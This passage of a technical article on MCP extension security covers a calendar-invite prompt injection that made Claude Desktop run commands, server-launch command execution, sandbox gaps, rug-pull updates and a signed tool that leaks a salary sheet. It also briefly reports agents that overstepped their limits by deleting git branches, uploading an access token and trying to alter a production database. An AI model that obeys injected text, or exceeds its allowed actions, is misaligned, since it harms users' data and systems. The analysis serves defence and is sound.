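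Paz objects to Claude passing text between the two extensions, from a low-risk action (reading a calendar) to a high-risk one (running a command). Other people can put text in a calendar by sending an invitation. Claude passed that text along in response to a vague request that most people would take to be about their schedule. Paz argues that such a transfer should never happen unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Until hosts have such a safeguard, LayerX recommends keeping MCP connectors off any system where security matters.

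Anthropic declined to change the product and said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises people to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

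This reply is stronger than it may first appear. Desktop Commander exists to run commands, and a user who wants an agent to do that has to accept some risk. An approval prompt would have shown the command before it ran, but the user had turned prompts off. LayerX's description of the attack as "zero-click" leaves out that decision. If Anthropic removed the option to turn prompts off, people who had weighed the risk would lose a feature they wanted, and others might approve each prompt without reading it.

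But the two sides are talking about different permissions. The user allowed Desktop Commander to run commands that Claude considered useful. The attack needed permission for Claude to run commands written by whoever sent the invitation, and no setting covered that. Anthropic's reply shows only that the user gave the first permission.

Turning off permission prompts also raises the risk of an extension, even though its code stays the same. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) classifies coding agents by what they may do without permission, so the same product can fall into different levels. A user who reviews every command has an obvious point of control over Desktop Commander, but if the prompts are off, the main protection against a hostile calendar entry is the model's judgement.

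### OX Security's claim about commands that start servers

In April 2026, OX Security claimed there was a broader problem with how software starts local servers. Anthropic's official MCP toolkits let developers start a stdio server by specifying a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users supply the command. The computer hosting the application ran any command they supplied, even if it didn't start a working MCP server.

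OX Security found related weaknesses elsewhere and ran commands on six companies' live services. Its report lists ten vulnerable products, three of which had patches at the time, and estimates that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. It also cites more than 150 million downloads, but that number is a poor measure of danger, because the risk to software built with these toolkits depends on whether someone untrustworthy can influence the command.

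A developer who types a command into a personal settings file gains no new power, because they can already run any program on that machine. But a visitor who enters a command in a web application may gain control of someone else's computer. If a prompt injection leads a coding agent to add a server to the host's settings, an outsider has in effect chosen what the user's machine will run.

OX Security counted Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the code editor Windsurf as vulnerable in this way. Only Windsurf needed no user action; it applied the change and ran the command immediately, according to bdtechtalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

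Anthropic told OX Security that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". This answer is reasonable for a host that shows the user the change and waits for a decision. It doesn't fit Windsurf, which didn't wait, or a web application, where the person supplying the command may be the attacker and the computer's owner sees no request.

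For those cases, Anthropic relies on a second argument, that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the toolkit. The technical case for this is good. Starting a program means running its code, and a host can't tell whether a program is a working MCP server without starting it. Even then, a malicious program could answer every MCP message correctly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* therefore says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO compared starting a server with installing an npm package. Installing a package can also run code, and developers don't usually call that a flaw in npm.

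OX Security's best evidence is that so many developers made the same mistake. Its researchers told Anthropic's defenders, in effect, that developers are not security engineers, and that a safer default in the official toolkits would protect projects whose developers had never thought about the problem. A warning in the documentation reaches only those who read it. After the report, Anthropic updated its guidance to advise caution with stdio, but OX Security considered the update inadequate.

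The company's proposed fixes vary in strength. One is a list of permitted commands, but Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had such a list, and the researchers got around it through npm and npx, two permitted programs that can download and run packages. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes another proposal, under which developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" explicitly. This would alert the developer of a web application before an outsider could supply a malicious command, though it wouldn't make the command safe. It would add little work for developers of ordinary local hosts.

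The toolkit does what a program launcher must do, as Anthropic says. But OX Security is also right that a launcher intended for thousands of developers could make its most dangerous use harder to reach by accident, and Anthropic can accept this without giving up its own point.

### What the user is supposed to understand

Both disputes depend partly on what people know when they install an extension or approve a new server.

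| Dispute | What Anthropic's position assumes | What the researchers' position assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Users know that an extension is a full program, and that turning off prompts also covers requests shaped by other people's text | Users expect an extension to have limits, as in a browser, and don't foresee that a calendar entry could lead to a command |
| Commands that start servers | Users who approve a settings change know that it can run a program, and developers know to keep outsiders away from the command | Many developers expect the official toolkit to be safe by default, and may not recognise the setting as a way to run code |

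Browser extensions are a natural comparison when a user installs a Claude Desktop Extension with one click. Chrome runs its extensions in a restricted environment, whereas LayerX found that Claude Desktop Extensions run without a sandbox. Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is more accurate, but users have to know to make it. LayerX and OX Security tested products, not users' understanding of them, so their work can't show how many users make the wrong comparison.

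Before one-click setup of a local server, the Model Context Protocol requires a warning that the step runs code on the user's system. It only recommends telling the user that the server has the same privileges as the client. A host can therefore meet every mandatory requirement without telling someone who installs a weather server that the program can read their files even if they refuse every request to fetch a forecast.

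## Can extensions be confined as shell commands are?

An operating system can stop a program from reading a key file even if no approval prompt mentions the file. Hosts use such confinement mainly for shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, covers the shell commands Claude runs and any programs those commands start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. The file tools still follow permission rules for each path, but a local MCP server runs with the user's full access. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code's built-in shell tool is therefore more restricted than a third-party MCP server running locally.

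Other products have the same gap. Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's computers, has a firewall for processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, according to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*. Zed restricts only its agent's terminal and fetch tools.

An unconfined server can also undermine the shell's sandbox. If a shell command can't reach a website, the model may be able to reach it through a server's tool, if the call is approved. A shell command could also try to add a server to the project's settings, and Claude Code would later start that server outside the sandbox. To prevent this, Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing `.mcp.json` and its own settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write.

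### Why the shell came first

Anthropic built the sandbox to contain commands written by the model. When Anthropic released it in October 2025, Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, and *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) gives approval fatigue as a main reason for adding the sandbox. The sandbox was also meant to limit the damage if a prompt injection misled Claude. It reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

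The model writes new shell commands all the time, so nobody can review them in advance, whereas an MCP server's code exists before the user installs it. This difference explains why Anthropic started with the shell, but it is a poor reason to leave servers unconfined, because few users read a server's code before installing it. Anthropic probably also started with the shell because it is easier to confine. Most commands in a project need the same folder, so one set of limits suits them all, while each server needs its own files and network addresses.

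The sandboxing technology could confine more than shell commands from the start. Anthropic's announcement already offered the underlying software for confining MCP servers. When Copilot's local sandbox appeared in June 2026, GitHub (2026) described isolating shell commands as a foundation for broader isolation. By November, Copilot CLI's sandbox also covered MCP servers.

### How a process sandbox works

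A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox gives the operating system rules for allowing or refusing those requests. For sandboxing, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and bubblewrap, an open-source program for Linux.

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working folder and a temporary folder, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users have to block those files themselves.

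The sandbox blocks a command's direct network access and sends its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved domains. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the name of the site but doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so it can't detect a stolen file being sent to an approved site. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

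Any program that a sandboxed process starts inherits these limits. This matters for MCP servers because the command in the settings file is often just a launcher that downloads and starts the real server.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a process could send out any key it can read. If it could write anywhere, it could alter a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and that program could then use the network.

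The sandbox also has to be running. If a package it requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though users can set Claude Code to refuse to start instead.

These mechanisms suit a local MCP server because it is an ordinary process on the user's machine. A remote server runs under an operating system its operator controls. The user's sandbox can block the connection to the server, but can't limit which files it opens or where it sends the data it receives.

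### Confining one server

Anthropic's sandbox runtime is the software behind Claude Code's shell sandbox, packaged so it can start any program. To confine a server, the user puts the runtime's command before the command that starts the server, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* shows. Claude Code doesn't do this automatically.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime by default blocks the network and permits writing only to a few folders of its own. The user then allows what the server needs. The runtime accepts a separate settings file for each launch, so a weather server can reach its forecast service but not change the project.

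Of the available remedies, this one fits a single server most closely, but the server fails until the user has found and allowed every folder and address it needs. If the launcher downloads the server at startup, the user also has to allow the package source and a folder for the download, and the server keeps that access while it runs. Installing the package beforehand avoids granting this extra access.

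The runtime is still a beta research preview, and an early bug shows why users should check that its limits work. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime did not properly enforce its network limit under the strictest policy, in which the user allows no domains. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

Copilot CLI requires less work from the user. Its sandbox is off by default, but GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* shows that once turned on, it covers MCP servers unless the user excludes them. The sandbox's network settings then also apply to connections to remote servers.

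Copilot's default file rules are tighter than Claude Code's. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, sandboxed tools can't read the whole home folder. But outbound internet access is on by default, and the readable locations can include package managers' settings and the access tokens stored in them. A malicious server might be able to read these tokens and send them out. Users can prevent this by limiting network access to particular sites or turning off access to developer tools' files.

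### Confining the whole host

Users can also start Claude Code itself through the runtime, which puts its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside one boundary. No server is left out by accident, but all of them share the same limits. Claude Code needs to write to the project and contact Anthropic, so the weather server can do both. If another tool needs access to a code-hosting site, the weather server gets that access too.

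Claude Code also needs to write to its own settings folder. A malicious server could use that access to save a hook or a new server, which would run unconfined the next time the user started Claude Code normally. The runtime protects some of the relevant files, and Anthropic advises users to block the rest. On Linux, the automatic protection doesn't cover projects the agent creates or downloads during the session.

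A container gives the host its own files and access to only the folders the user chooses to share from their machine. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that blocks every address the user hasn't approved. A virtual machine separates the host further by giving it its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Both take more effort to set up, and programs installed only on the user's machine may not work inside them. Neither prevents changes to the shared project folder or misuse of outside accounts whose credentials are available inside.

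Anthropic tells users who skip permission prompts to run Claude Code inside the runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. It considers the shell sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended work, because the sandbox covers only shell commands.

Even a confined agent can use unconfined servers. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in small virtual machines and connects them to MCP servers through a gateway. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local stdio servers run on the user's machine, outside the virtual machine. A server registered as a packaged image at least runs in Docker, but one registered as an ordinary command runs a stranger's code directly on the machine, without confinement.

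### Using a remote server instead

If a supplier offers a remote version of its server, the user can avoid running the supplier's code locally. The remote server can't do work that depends on local files unless the host sends it their contents.

Moving an action to another computer doesn't remove the need to review access, credentials and results, as Microsoft notes about remote work in general. A remote server therefore suits a service that already holds the user's data, such as an online project tracker. Using one for a tool that only reformats local documents would needlessly send private files to an outside company.

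The table compares these remedies with VS Code's own server sandbox.

| Remedy | What it confines | What it doesn't confine | On by default? | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's runtime around one server | That server and the programs it starts | The host, its hooks and other servers | No | Anything that needs a folder or address the user hasn't allowed |
| Claude Code inside the runtime | The host, its hooks and its local servers, under shared limits | Remote servers | No | Sign-in and tools, until the user allows what they need |
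| Claude Code in a container or virtual machine | Everything that runs inside | Remote servers, and local servers that a gateway runs elsewhere | No | Tools that depend on programs or files outside |
| Copilot CLI's sandbox | Shell commands and local servers | What remote servers do | No, but it covers servers once on | Tools that need blocked files or local network services |
| VS Code's server sandbox | Each local stdio server the user selects | Other servers, including all remote ones | No | Servers that need blocked files or sites; unavailable on Windows |
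| Remote server instead of a local one | Keeps the server's code off the user's machine | Data sent to the operator and access to outside accounts | Depends on the supplier | Work that needs local files or programs |

### VS Code exchanges prompts for limits

VS Code can sandbox a local stdio server on macOS and Linux. The user turns this on in the server's settings entry and lists the folders the server can write to and the sites it can contact. These permissions apply only to that server. The user can also block a folder, such as the one that holds login keys, for every sandboxed server in the settings file.

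When the sandbox is on, VS Code also approves the server's tool calls automatically. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* explains that this is "because the server runs in a controlled environment". Microsoft's *Extending agents with MCP servers* gives the example of Playwright, a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. Without a sandbox, the user might have to approve every step of a visit to a website.

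This trade is reasonable if the agent is reading public web pages, where prompts would be frequent and a mistaken click would usually do little harm. The trade is much less reasonable if the browser is logged in to an online shop or a company's administration site. The sandbox protects files on the user's machine, but it won't stop the agent from placing an order on a site the user has allowed.

Replacing permission prompts with sandbox limits works better for shell commands than for MCP servers. A command that runs a project's tests often needs no network access, so a sandbox can contain most of the harm it might do. But people often install MCP servers to reach outside services. The user then has to allow that connection and usually supply a credential, and the most serious harm may come through the connection.

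The automatic approval also means that someone who sandboxes a server because they distrust it loses the chance to refuse its calls. Marking a destructive tool as ineligible for automatic approval might restore its prompt, but Microsoft doesn't specify which setting takes priority.

VS Code doesn't need to tie approval prompts to sandboxing. Claude Code has a mode that keeps the usual prompts for sandboxed shell commands. Even in the mode that approves those commands automatically, a rule to ask before a particular command, such as `git push`, still produces a prompt. VS Code could similarly sandbox a server and still ask before calls that change something on an outside service.

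The option may not last long in its present form. Microsoft demonstrates it with the Local harness, an older system for running agents that will be removed from VS Code in February 2027. The settings format that Copilot sessions read directly does not support limits for individual servers. Their sandbox can cover MCP servers if the user configures it, so users who switch should check that their old restrictions still apply.

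### A database server with one folder and one address

Suppose a local MCP server lets an agent query a company's sales database and save the results as spreadsheets. The server needs to write only to the `reports` folder and connect only to the database's network address. The user allows both, blocks all other writes and connections, and stops the server from reading personal files in the home folder.

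The server may not work under these rules. Most database drivers, the components programs use to communicate with databases, ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, these direct connections fail even if the user has allowed the database's address. A server wrapped in the runtime should have the same problem, because the runtime uses the same isolation.

Anthropic's solution for a shell command that needs the database is to run it outside the sandbox. Running a server outside the sandbox would give up the protection altogether. A container with a firewall is a better choice, because the firewall can allow a direct connection to the database and block all other connections. Another option is a server that reaches the database through a web service and supports the proxy.

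In Claude Code's sandbox on macOS, the setting that allows connections to a database on the user's own machine also opens every other service there that accepts local connections. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own private version of the local network, so it can't connect directly to the database.

Once the server works within its limits, they stop some harms and leave others.

| What the server might do | Do the limits stop it? | Reason |
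|---|---|---|
| Read a login key in the home folder | Yes | The user has blocked reading there, which Claude Code's default rules would not do |
| Send sales data to an unknown website | Yes | The server can connect only to the database |
| Change a file that runs when the user opens a terminal | Yes | The file is outside `reports` |
| Start another program to do any of these | Yes | The new program inherits the limits |
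| Delete last month's reports | No | The server needs to write to that folder |
| Erase the sales table | No | The server needs the connection, and its account may permit the change |
| Return customer records that nobody asked for | No | Results go back through the host |
| Return a prompt injection stored in a sales record | No | The text comes from the permitted database |

The last two can combine. Text in a sales record might lead the model to request customer data and send it out with an email connector. The database server would never contact a forbidden address, but the data would still leave the company. The copied Postmark server stole emails by adding a hidden recipient, which it could also have done inside a sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark.

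The database password needs separate protection. Copilot CLI can give a sandboxed server a placeholder credential and have its proxy insert the real one into outgoing requests. This works only for credentials in the headers of encrypted web requests, so an ordinary database driver still needs the actual password. The network limit stops the server from sending the password to an unknown site, but the server could still include it in a result.

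To reduce the remaining harms, the user has to narrow the server's access. A read-only database account limited to the necessary sales tables would keep customer records stored elsewhere out of reach. Backups would make deleted reports recoverable. With those measures in place, letting the server run without prompts is reasonable. If the account can also change data, however, VS Code's automatic approval would remove the prompt before a command that erases the sales table, and the sandbox would not block the command.

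## What happens to trust when an approved extension changes?

The limits on the sales database server fit what the server did on the day the user set them. Its supplier can release a different version the next day, and the user's approval will usually cover it too.

Built-in tools also change, but only with the host's releases. The same company updates both the tool and its permission rules, so it can add a safeguard in the same release as a risky new option. An MCP server's supplier updates it on a separate schedule. The server can gain tools, change their descriptions, run new code or pass to a new operator without changing its name. Anthropic makes MCP toolsets in Managed Agents require approval by default because a server might add tools.

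Researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull". *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with describing it first. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a tool that supplies a daily wallpaper. The provider later changes the tool to also search the Documents folder for financial files and upload them. The tool keeps its name and version number, so nothing triggers the host to request approval again.

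Honest changes also make approvals out of date. A supplier may add a delete tool because customers requested one, but a user who approved the server when it could only read has never considered whether the agent should delete anything.

### Which changes a host can detect

| Change | Example | Can the host detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A notes server adds `delete_note` | Yes, by comparing the new tool list with the old one |
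| Reworded description | A search tool's description now tells the model to use it before any other tool | Yes, if the host saved the old description |
| New code behind the same description | `read_note` starts sending copies of notes to an advertiser | Not on a remote server; on a local one, only by checking the program's files |
| New launch command | The settings entry for `notes` now starts a different program | Yes, by comparing the settings entry with the approved one |

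New code can do the most harm, and no change is harder to detect. One added line of code made the copied Postmark server malicious. A change of operator can be just as hard to notice. If a company sells its server's domain, the host keeps connecting to the same address, and the certificate is still valid.

*MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, includes two slower versions of the problem. In one, an attacker compromises a component that the server depends on, so the server's developer may not know about the change. In the other, the supplier makes a series of small changes, none of which looks alarming alone.

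Hosts often miss even the changes they could detect. *MCP-38* reported in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users to changed tool definitions. *ETDI* gives two reasons: clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition after approval, and nothing prompts the user if the tool's identifier stays the same.

### Tool lists after the July 2026 revision

The July revision of Model Context Protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time but not from one connection to another. The list can still differ between users, because a server may offer only the tools that a user's login permits. A company's security reviewer may therefore examine a shorter list than some employees will get.

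The revision also changed how servers announce updates. According to Model Context Protocol, a host now opens a stream called `subscriptions/listen` and requests specific kinds of notice. A notice about tools indicates only that the list has changed. To find out what changed, the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with a saved copy. Servers should keep their tools in a consistent order, which makes the comparison easier. According to Model Context Protocol, the official Python toolkit deletes its cached list before the application receives the notice, so the application needs its own copy to make the comparison.

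Hosts can reuse a list instead of fetching it each time. Every list must now include `ttlMs`, its lifetime in milliseconds. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives an example value of 300,000, which lets the host treat the list as fresh for five minutes after receiving it. After that, the host fetches the list again the next time it needs it. A change notice ends the five minutes early. If the new fetch fails, the host may keep using the old list.

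A list's lifetime is only an estimate. According to Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, a server may change its list sooner and doesn't have to support change notices. Long lists arrive in pages with separate lifetimes, so a host can end up with a mix of old and new pages. If the server marks a list as public, a gateway may store it and pass it to other users.

These rules help hosts keep their lists current, but they don't require a host to tell the user about a change or ask for approval again. In an interactive session, Claude Code fetches the new list when a notice arrives, so the model can request a new tool without the user reconnecting the server. The permission policy then determines whether the call runs.

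Claude Code can also miss a change for some time. Anthropic says that if a notice stream keeps closing, Claude Code reopens it five times in an hour and then waits about six hours before trying again. During that time it keeps the last tool list it fetched. The server always runs its current code, so Claude Code may be relying on an outdated description of a tool.

### What hosts tie approval to

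Most approvals, including Claude Code's allow rules and the approvals Codex remembers, refer to a server or tool by name. Users can understand these names, but a supplier can change almost everything about the server or tool while keeping its name.

Security tester Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that Claude Code also used names for a different kind of approval, the one that lets a project's server start. Versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 saved only the approved server's name. If someone later changed the command in the project's `.mcp.json` file but kept the name, Claude Code started the new program without asking. Later versions may differ. Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability, replying that anyone able to change the file already has significant trust within the project. Users can run `claude mcp reset-project-choices` to clear their saved choices and make Claude Code ask again.

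A host can avoid this problem by tying approval to the server's configuration, including its command or web address. For a stricter check, it can also use a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file or text and changes whenever the contents do.

| Approval | What the host ties it to | What can change without a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code rule for a whole server | Server name | Tools, descriptions and code |
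| Claude Code rule for one tool | Server and tool names | The tool's description and code |
| Claude Code approval of a project's server, as Belt tested it | Server name | All of these, and the launch command |
| VS Code trust in a server declared in the workspace | The workspace | All of these, and the launch command |
| VS Code trust in a server declared elsewhere | Configuration | Tools, descriptions and code |
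| Hash of a tool's definition | Exact text of the definition | The tool's code |
| Hash of a local server's files | Exact code | Anything the program downloads while running |

VS Code prompts the user again when a server's configuration changes, but not if the server is declared in the workspace, even though a stranger's contribution is more likely to change the workspace's settings file than the user's own settings file.

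### Breen's finding and the vendors' replies

In Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026), Kev Breen describes how trust in a whole folder can carry over to a stranger's code. In his example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusts its folder in Claude Code. Months later, the maintainer switches the folder to a contributor's branch, a version of the project with a proposed fix. That branch declares an MCP server with a familiar name but a malicious command. When the maintainer opens Claude Code to review the fix, the command runs before they type anything, even if they haven't signed in.

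Breen saw no prompt about the server, although interactive sessions show one, according to Anthropic's documentation. Breen's account doesn't explain why. The user may have approved all the project's servers earlier, or the project's settings may have included approval for this one, which Claude Code accepts in a trusted folder.

Anthropic told Breen that the behaviour was "working as designed". Under its workspace trust model, a user who trusts a folder also trusts the project's configuration and anything later checked out into that folder, including other branches. Anthropic compared this with VS Code's Workspace Trust, and the comparison is accurate for VS Code's current rule for workspace servers.

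The security company Mindgard had reported the same pattern in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three vendors declined to treat it as a vulnerability. OpenAI argued that asking for approval again after every change could cause approval fatigue, especially if several developer tools prompted users about the same change. Mindgard replied that projects rarely change their server settings, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Mindgard gives no figures, but its claim is plausible for launch commands.

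Check Point Research found that Cursor, too, tied approval to a server's name, but Cursor's maker responded differently and had a fix within 13 days. The flaw, CVE-2025-54136, has a severity of 7.2 out of 10. Mindgard also presents VS Code as a good example, quoting documentation, now out of date, that said VS Code required confirmation whenever a workspace server's configuration changed.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when a team has already merged a malicious change. Developers who download the merged code will probably build or test it, which could run malicious code anyway. The argument is weaker for Breen's maintainer, who opened the branch to decide whether to accept it. Reading a stranger's code in an ordinary editor doesn't normally run it, but opening the folder in Claude Code did.

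Breen and Mindgard propose much the same remedy. The host would hash the configuration files when the user grants trust, check them at each start and ask the user again if they have changed. Mindgard would also hash the scripts those files refer to, which would close the gap in Joshi's rule for hooks. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw trust. Breen accepts that some users will click through the new prompts and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes.

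A hash of the settings also misses changes to a package that the server's command downloads. Belt warns that an attacker could publish a malicious version of such a package, but the hash Belt proposes would stay the same, because the command would not have changed.

### Pinning a version or a publisher

Users can close that gap by pinning the version, which means naming an exact release in the command. Updating then requires editing the settings, which the host can detect. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the line of code that copied their emails.

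Pinning also blocks security fixes, so a user who pins a flawed but non-malicious server stays exposed until they change the version. A pinned package may still download newer versions of its dependencies unless those are pinned too. Users can't pin a remote server's code, because the operator chooses which code runs.

A signature allows updates but restricts who can supply them. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the host saves, or pins, the matching public key. The host then accepts any release that the key verifies. This blocks an impostor who copies the server's name without having the private key, but it still lets through a malicious update from the real publisher or an honest publisher's release that contains a compromised component.

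Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) write in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature proves who published the exact code, but not what that code does with data.

### A signed tool that leaks a salary sheet

To demonstrate this, the researchers built a signed tool that sends scanned documents to an outside service to extract their text. In one call, the tool handles a salary sheet meant only for the human resources department and secretly keeps a copy in memory. In a later call, the agent uses the tool to send an invoice to the service, which is allowed to see financial documents, and the tool adds the salary sheet to the request. The signature is valid, the address is permitted, and the agent gets the text it requested.

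The researchers tested this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's defence for MCP tools, which limits the files and network destinations a tool can reach. In the four configurations that enforce these limits in the operating system's kernel, MCPGuard blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. The salary sheet still leaked in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug, because MCPGuard controls where a program can send data, not which documents it includes. A server sandbox that allows a connection has the same limitation.

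A larger comparison followed, with 52 signed releases that contained hidden code. Each protected document had a unique marker planted in it, and it counted as a leak whenever a marker reached a destination that wasn't allowed to receive it. Each row of the table, down to the row for the new process, adds a protection to the row above it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
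| Sensitivity labels on the tool's results | 108 (70.6%) |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| A new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution, the researchers' defence | 0 |

One release differed from the clean version only in a compromised component. It leaked in every run with the signature check, and adding labels and limits did not help.

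Checks before installation also missed many of the releases. A scan of the code flagged only one of the 52 after the researchers had disguised the hidden parts. A trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. It missed others partly because some hidden code stays inactive until something triggers it, such as a marker in a document.

### Giving each copy only the data it needs

Germline execution loads the tool, without evaluating its code, into a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes disposable copies of that process and gives each copy only the documents that that copy's destination is allowed to receive.

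Suppose one call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet. The first copy receives only the invoice and contacts the text-extraction service. The second receives both documents and returns a result to the agent, but the system never delivers its requests to the service. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service never receives the salary sheet. The system discards each copy after use, so neither can carry the salary sheet into a later call.

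A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97. The researchers also ran four unmodified official MCP servers. Over 780 calls, the results matched those of the unprotected servers except for the time reported by a clock tool. The median delay was 1.2 to 18.4 milliseconds without protection and 39 to 110 with it. A user would hardly notice the added delay when the model takes seconds to respond.

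Whoever sets up the system has the harder job of labeling the data and deciding which destinations may see each label. The guarantee also depends on the operating system keeping the copies isolated, and it doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of requests. The prototype runs Python servers on Linux. It can't copy a remote server, so it applies the strictest labels to that server's replies.

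The researchers created all the malicious releases themselves, so their percentages are useful for comparing defences but don't measure how often real signed servers leak data. The defence also covers only leaks, so a tool could still send a harmful command to a permitted service, such as one to delete a record.

### A notes server that learns to delete

Suppose a user installs a local server called `notes`, which connects to an online note-taking service. The server's launch command downloads the latest release each time it runs.

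- **1 March:** The user approves the server, which offers two reading tools, `search_notes` and `read_note`.
- **1 June:** The supplier adds `delete_note`. The host fetches the new list, and the model can now request the tool.
- **1 September:** The supplier changes the code of `read_note` so that it deletes each note after returning it. The tool's name, description and schema stay the same.

The table assumes that everything covered by the user's approval runs without a prompt.

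| What the host ties the approval to | `delete_note` in June | `read_note` in September |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Runs | Runs |
| Tool name | Asks | Runs and deletes the note |
| Configuration, with no version pinned | Runs | Runs and deletes the note |
| Configuration, with the March version pinned | Unavailable until the user changes the version and approves it | Keeps running the March code |
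| Hash of each tool's definition | Asks | Runs and deletes the note |
| Hash of the server's code | Host asks before starting the new release | Host asks before starting the new release |
| Publisher's key | Runs | Runs and deletes the note |

Approving tools by name is the easiest improvement, because Claude Code, Codex and VS Code already allow it. In June, it works as well as hashing each tool's definition. A hash would also detect if the supplier reworded `read_note` or gave it a new input, but not the September change, which affects only the code.

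Only the pinned version and the code hash catch the September change. From a prompt about a new release, the user learns that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful. Most users can't read the code to check, and refusing every update would leave them without fixes. If the supplier hosted the server remotely, users could neither read the code nor refuse an update.

A read-only login to the note-taking service would block both deletions, even where the host runs the calls without asking.

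## Is origin a good guide to risk?

The notes server had the same supplier in March and September, yet its tools became riskier twice in between. Checking origin can't detect such changes, but it has advantages that other tests lack.

### Why hosts start with origin

A host can determine a tool's origin before any code runs. This matters most for local servers, because checks of a tool's behaviour, or even its description, come too late to stop the code the server runs at startup.

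Checking origin also costs almost nothing, whereas an AI reviewer has to process part of the conversation for every call it judges.

A prompt injection may persuade a model that a deletion is routine, but it can't change whether a tool is built in or comes from an MCP server. Companies that use AI reviewers have to guard against persuasion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer isn't shown the agent's own messages, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision.

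Origin can also identify who is responsible for a tool. If a built-in tool has a flaw, the host's maker can fix it in the next release, and customers know whom to hold to account. Users of the copied Postmark server had no accountable supplier to fix it and had to remove the package themselves.

The best argument for judging risk by origin is that a host's maker knows more about its own tools than about outside ones. Claude Code's auto mode skips its AI reviewer for a fixed list of built-in tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Anthropic can vouch for those tools but not for an outside search tool, which may be just as harmless. Asking users about outside tools therefore reflects the maker's limited knowledge and doesn't imply that the suppliers are dishonest.

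### Where origin misleads

This argument supports trusting a built-in search tool but not a built-in shell, because the model writes the shell's commands. Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to an overeager model, so a stricter check on suppliers would not have helped.

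The calendar attack on Claude Desktop used a third-party tool that runs commands, but a built-in shell would have worked just as well. Model Context Protocol notes that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether the shell is provided over MCP or built into the host.

A trusted tool can also deliver text from people the user has no reason to trust. An email tool from a reputable company, for example, can deliver email from anyone. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that strangers can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. A rule that allows any action by an official server would allow every one of these steps.

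Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", also lists 14 earlier cases of data theft demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025. Most of them affected well-known companies' own assistants, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Microsoft Copilot.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

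- Access to private data
- Exposure to untrusted content
- A way to send information out

Someone who controls a small part of the untrusted content can use prompt injection to make the model fetch private data and send it out.

Suppose the owner of an online shop uses an agent with three tools, all from the company that makes the shop's software.

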